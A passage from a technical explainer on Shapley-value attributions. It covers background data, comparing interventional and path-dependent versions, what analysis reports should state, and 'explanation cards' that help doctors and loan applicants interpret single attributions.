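The check is weak evidence that the individual attributions are accurate. Kernel SHAP fits its attributions by a weighted regression that always includes the empty and full coalitions and gives both enormous weight. This makes the sum almost exactly right, even if the explainer sampled far too few of the other coalitions.

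Changing the background data can show whether the software uses it. In the tree example, if the background contains only the 50 cases with $x_1 = 1$, the interventional attributions of the two features change from 0.3 and 0.3 to 0 and 0.2, because $x_1$ no longer distinguishes the input from the background cases. The path-dependent attributions stay at 0.45 and 0.15. If a real model's attributions don't change at all when the background changes a lot, the software isn't using the background. Software may also use only some of the rows. Since release 0.52.0, SHAP logs a message when it does this.

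**Comparing the two versions.** The analyst can explain the same few hundred cases with both versions and count how often the top three features are the same. To judge how much of the disagreement is sampling error, the analyst also needs this count for two runs of the same version with different random seeds. If the two runs agree for 90% of the cases and the two versions for only 60%, the choice of value function matters for these data, and functional ANOVA can help to find out why. Older releases of shapr used the seed 1 by default, so the analyst has to change it between runs to avoid getting identical results whatever the sampling error.

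### What a report should state

Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that researchers should report these with any ranking or heatmap. They trace many disagreements between attributions to five choices that users rarely see: the value function, the reference, the path from the reference to the input, the distribution of perturbed inputs, and the rule for passing credit through a network. They cite work by Krishna and colleagues that applied six methods to the same predictions on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between pairs of explanations. Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for papers that use attributions.

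Their five choices cover many kinds of method, and the first two matter most for Shapley values. But a reader interpreting or repeating a Shapley analysis also needs to know how the software estimated the values and whether it grouped features. The table gives an example for a lender explaining why it refused a loan.

| Item | Example | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | Interventional | A zero means something different in each version |
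| Background data | 500 random applicants approved in 2025 | Another group could give another main reason |
| Estimator | SHAP 0.52.0, tree explainer, log odds | Defaults, scales and errors differ between releases |
| Groups | None | Grouping can change the credit of every feature |
| Question answered | Which entries moved this score away from those of approved applicants? | The credits are not advice on what to change |

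A report on a conditional analysis should also list every feature the analyst included, even those the model doesn't use. It should name the method used to estimate the dependence between features and state how well that method predicted the model's output.

The number of sampled coalitions is not enough to judge the accuracy of the estimates, because accuracy also depends on how the coalitions are sampled and weighted. Olsen and Jullum found that pairing each coalition with its complement and correcting the weights gave the usual accuracy with only 5% to 50% as many coalitions. Repeating the calculation and reporting the spread of the results is more useful. Another reason to report the software's release number is that some releases contain errors. In March 2025, for example, SHAP 0.47.1 corrected wrong attributions for missing values in some tree models.

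### Explanation cards

A doctor or loan applicant who reads a single attribution would get little from a list of technical settings. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* therefore proposes that the provider add a card that tells the reader which conclusions are justified. Its example is a heart disease model that gives a 43-year-old patient an attribution of −0.22 for age. The doctor might draw three conclusions from this number and a plot of other patients' attributions:

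- Similar patients have similar attributions for age.
- The patient's predicted risk would be higher if he were ten years older, because 53-year-olds in the plot have an attribution of about zero.
- Predicted risk rises with age in general.

The first of these can be false if the model's output changes abruptly between similar patients. The other two can be false if the model contains interactions, because changing the patient's age may also change the attributions of his other features. In one of the paper's plots, the attributions seem to rise with age, but the patient's prediction falls when only his age increases.

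The card shows the attributions for the 50 most similar patients and a curve fitted to them. For each of these patients, the provider also varies age while keeping the other features fixed, and records how the prediction changes. Two dotted lines mark the largest and smallest changes. If the lines are close to the curve, the doctor can read the curve as the approximate effect of age on the prediction for patients like this one. If they are far from it, the card includes a warning against reading it this way.

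The paper also proves that the model is nearly additive in a region if each attribution there depends almost only on its own feature. If other features contribute a variance of at most $\varepsilon$ to each of $d$ attributions, an additive model fits with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. With ten features and a standard deviation of 0.01 from other features in each attribution, the root mean squared error is at most 0.1. The error is this large only if all ten deviations add up in the same direction, so it is better for the provider to measure it directly.

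The card is meant to shift responsibility from the user to the provider, who can run the model as often as necessary. The EU AI Act does not require explanation cards, but the paper suggests that they could help providers comply with Article 13. From December 2027, this article will require providers of high-risk systems to give the organizations that use them the information they need to interpret the output.

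The card's dotted lines, like the interventional version, can depend on off-manifold inputs, such as a 53-year-old with the heart rate of a much younger person. A provider can reduce this problem by varying age only within the range of the similar patients. The card would also need to name the background data, since the −0.22 compares the patient with the people in that data.
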